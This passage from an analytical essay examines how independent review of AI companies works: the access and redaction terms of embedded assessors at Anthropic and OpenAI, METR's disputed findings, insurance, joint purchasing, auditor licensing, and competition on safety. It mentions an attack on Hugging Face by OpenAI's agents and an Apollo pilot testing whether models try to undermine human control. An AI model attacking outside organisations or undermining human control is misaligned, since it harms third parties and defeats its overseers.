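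Raising review standards rewards the best vendors, but it also makes the market slightly more attractive to the worst. Vendors in the middle have good reason to oppose it. eBay could overrule sellers in that position because it runs the marketplace, has records of past sales and earns more when buyers trust sellers. An AI certifier that depends on vendors' fees and never sees what happens after a sale would find the same decision much harder.

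### The terms given to embedded assessors

A demanding standard also needs a reviewer who can investigate freely and publish the results. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced arrangements with embedded assessors, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied the six METR employees with equipment and workspace but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

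OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, instead describes four pilots on separate subjects. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor and company | Subject | Team and length | Particular limits |
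|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad risk assessments | Six people, continuing | Some redactions; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people, four months | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not announced | One training run in the first phase |
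| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Not announced | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though some findings will be public |

The rule about staff conversations could matter a great deal. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a test, Apollo couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone. But it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions, so readers would at least know that a gap existed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as essential to the pilot.

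NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further restrictions. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

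Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on a finding about an unreleased model, but customers wouldn't hear about it.

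Goodfire is the least like an outside reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a buyer shouldn't give it the same weight as an independent assessment.

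Anthropic's written terms are better, but METR's first big report from inside the company shows how much evidence redaction can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

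That work began two months before Anthropic announced the six-person arrangement, so the same terms may not apply to later reports. For the risk review published with it, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, saying the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Fear of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the material, but a weaker reason not to show it to a committee in confidence.

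METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could not have made that correction from the public version alone.

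Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company to be a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's public disagreement suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, and a reviewer that depends on a company for access may soften its findings in ways that readers can't detect.

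### Insurers, large buyers and licences

An insurer has a stronger reason than most buyers to find out which reviews work, because it loses money if it trusts a bad one. At the earlier leak rates, if each leak costs $1 million, a careful vendor should pay $10,000 a year for cover and a careless one $50,000. An insurer that thinks each type equally likely and can't tell them apart has to charge both at least $30,000. If it sees the results of a review that careful vendors pass 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, it can charge vendors that pass $20,000 and the rest $45,000, so passing saves a vendor $25,000 a year. If careless vendors passed 80% of the time, the saving would be only about $8,000.

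Insurers also see claims from many vendors. A hospital may never learn that one auditor's clients leak data twice as often as another's, but an insurer that covers enough clients of each could notice and stop giving discounts for the first auditor's reports. Fire insurers had a similar interest in the 1890s, when they backed the American product-testing laboratory now called UL Solutions.

AI insurance may not have enough claims yet for insurers to tell which reviewers are reliable. If an insurer covers 100 vendors and one to five of them have a serious leak each year, it will take years to distinguish a good reviewer from a lucky one, and the vendors will have changed their models many times by then. Insurers can also decline the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. AIUC sells cover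 linked to its own certificate, but there seems to be no public data on how much its premiums depend on test results or whether certified agents produce fewer claims.

Large buyers could raise review standards faster, because a vendor can't easily ignore a customer that accounts for a tenth of its sales. They can also share the cost of finding out which reviews are strict. If 200 hospitals split a $200,000 test of the leading billing agents, each pays $1,000, and the reviewer works for the buyers instead of the vendors. American hospitals already buy medical supplies jointly, so the arrangement would be familiar. But a hospital that doesn't contribute will still benefit if vendors improve, so each has a reason to let others pay. Many large buyers also seem content so far to ask only whether a certificate exists, which encourages vendors to buy the cheapest one.

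Governments can go further by licensing reviewers and punishing bad ones. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and fines them. In a 2011 study, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left this market after the act. The firms that left had done worse work on average than those that stayed, and the auditors that replaced them were more willing to warn investors that a company might fail. But the act left companies paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly, which did not pass.

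The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would license the verifiers of AI companies. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the Democrat Sam Liccardo had decided not to co-sponsor Obernolte's then-forthcoming bill. There seems to be no record of Congress passing it by early December, so AI vendors and their reviewers can't count on a federal licence. A licensing law would help most if it gave somebody the power to repeat reviewers' work, since the Gujarat auditors falsified reports even though they too needed certification.

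### Whether one careful company pulls its rivals upward

Anthropic has long argued that it can start a race to the top by adopting a safety practice first, so that rivals feel pressure to match it. If so, standards could rise without a regulator. One test is whether rivals copied a practice before governments asked for it.

Anthropic often cites published safety policies as an example of rising standards. It released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But before OpenAI released its document, the British government had already asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies by the next summit, in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published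 theirs that month. Anthropic's example probably influenced what the documents looked like, while the summits did more to get the slower companies to write one.

Anthropic wasn't always first, either. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests before release since GPT-4. That model came out in March 2023, four months before seven companies voluntarily promised the White House outside testing.

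A better example of voluntary imitation comes from early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This was half a year before the White House accord. A European code of practice already called for outside evaluation in some cases, but Meta had refused to sign it, so the code doesn't readily explain why Meta took part. Joining may have been easier because the companies did it together and could approve what METR disclosed about them.

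The adoption of embedded assessors is the closest test of the claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving assessors employee-like access in September 2026 and called on other developers to do the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed with a matching promise on September 12, more than two weeks before the accord in which the White House obtained its promise of outside auditors. But details of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face had also just alarmed the public, and Altman might have had to offer something even if Amodei had said nothing.

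The pilots OpenAI delivered in November were much weaker than what Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and didn't mention the pledge. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so it may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Competition led both companies to make the promise within days of each other, but it hasn't yet led both to adopt the practice. Buyers who hear that both have "embedded assessors" could easily miss the difference, and assurance levels are supposed to prevent that kind of confusion.

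Anthropic's record is also uneven. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that the company had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. This was five weeks after the institute's embarrassing report on Mythos 5. The break was short, since Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But the refusal shows that a developer can turn a reviewer away without breaking any rule, which makes the institute's access look less secure than the November test alone would suggest.

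None of these episodes shows customers rewarding the more careful company. Public alarm, governments and the companies' own employees are more plausible sources of pressure. In July, for example, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter asking for help to slow the technology down. Such pressure can lead developers to compete to raise standards, but they may stop when public attention moves on.

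### Harm to outsiders and the cost to small vendors

Even a perfect review gives buyers little reason to pay to prevent harm to other people, and insurance changes this only if the law makes the vendor or its customer liable. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging because pollution mostly harms a plant's neighbours rather than its customers, yet plants cleaned up. The audit reports went to a regulator that could punish the plants, and honest auditors made its threats more believable. For harms such as cyberattacks by strangers using a vendor's model, review probably also needs an authority that receives the reports and can punish vendors.

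Stricter standards can also protect large vendors from smaller competitors, which have fewer customers to spread the cost of a review across. If a demanding review cost $500,000, a startup with five customers would pay $100,000 per customer, the full price of a safe agent in the worked example. A large vendor might support making the review compulsory, even if its own agent were no safer than the startup's. Hospitals would then have fewer agents to choose from and might pay more for them.

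A central pool could reduce this problem by charging vendors in proportion to their sales, though large vendors would then pay for their competitors' reviews. Standards could also be stricter for companies whose products can do more damage, as when Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 only for developers closest to the state of the art. But a startup's billing agent can hold as many patients' records as a large company's, and a hospital can't safely accept a weaker test of it just because the startup is small.
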